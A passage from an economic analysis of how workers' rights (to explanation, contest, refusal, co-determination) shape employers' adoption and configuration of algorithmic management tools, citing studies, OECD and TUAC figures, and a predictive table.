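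How these rights change employers' reasons to adopt algorithmic management depends heavily on whether people distrust AI managers more than older software. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes five studies in which some participants received instructions and feedback from a manager based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. These participants reported lower status and more negative emotions. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, by contrast, workers stayed motivated even when an AI manager cut their pay. If the second result holds in long-term jobs, distrust will be low, and more employers will be in the lower half of the adoption table, where every right reduces profit. Employers would then probably oppose these rights more, while workers would have less power to win them by bargaining.

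### Which tools each right screens out

Rights can change which tools employers choose, as well as how many employers adopt them. A right to contest mainly penalises tools that make mistakes. The $30 per worker in the adoption table could mean that one worker in ten challenges a decision each year, at $300 per challenge. If a tracker kept counting blocked aisles as idle time and half of the workers complained, the cost would rise to $150 per worker. With high distrust, the net would then fall from $420 to $300, the same as with no rights. The employer could avoid this by correcting how the tracker counts idle time. But it could still use an accurate tracker to enforce a punishing quota, because there would be no errors to correct.

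Individual refusal works against tools that need everyone to take part. If 30% of workers leave a shared scheduling system and its benefit falls by half, to $450, the net with high distrust is only $150. A fatigue alarm keeps its value for each driver who wants one, however many others refuse. The same reasoning gives a prediction for each of the main rights:

| Right | Tools it discourages | Tools it hardly affects |
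|---|---|---|
| To an explanation | Scores and pay offers that depend on workers not knowing the rule | A harsh quota with a clear rule |
| To contest | Tools that often make serious mistakes | An accurate tracker with a harsh quota |
| To refuse individually | Rankings, shared schedules and anything many workers dislike | Tools that most workers want |
| To co-determination | Individual records used for discipline, and tools with too little benefit to be worth negotiating over | Team averages, and tools that also make the work easier |
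| To be free of a banned practice | That practice, however profitable | Close substitutes |

The evidence fits these predictions only loosely. In the European countries the OECD surveyed, firms were less likely to adopt tools that collect sensitive data, such as the content of calls or health information, than tools that record working time or completed tasks. TUAC reports that 55% of American firms monitor workers' conversations and messages, compared with 6% in the European countries. This gap is much wider than the one for algorithmic management in general, as we would expect if European rights especially discourage the most intrusive tools. But the figure for Japan is 8%, and Japanese firms use few tools of any kind, so low adoption can have causes other than the law. The OECD mentions attitudes and negotiations with staff as other possible reasons.

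A better test would look at how employers configure the same product. Many companies use one vendor's software in several countries, and the vendor's records would show whether managers in each country can see individual scores, how long the system keeps those scores, and whether it can draft a warning. If a company turns these functions off in its German warehouses but leaves them on in similar American ones, co-determination has probably changed the tool, even though the warehouses in both countries count as adopters.
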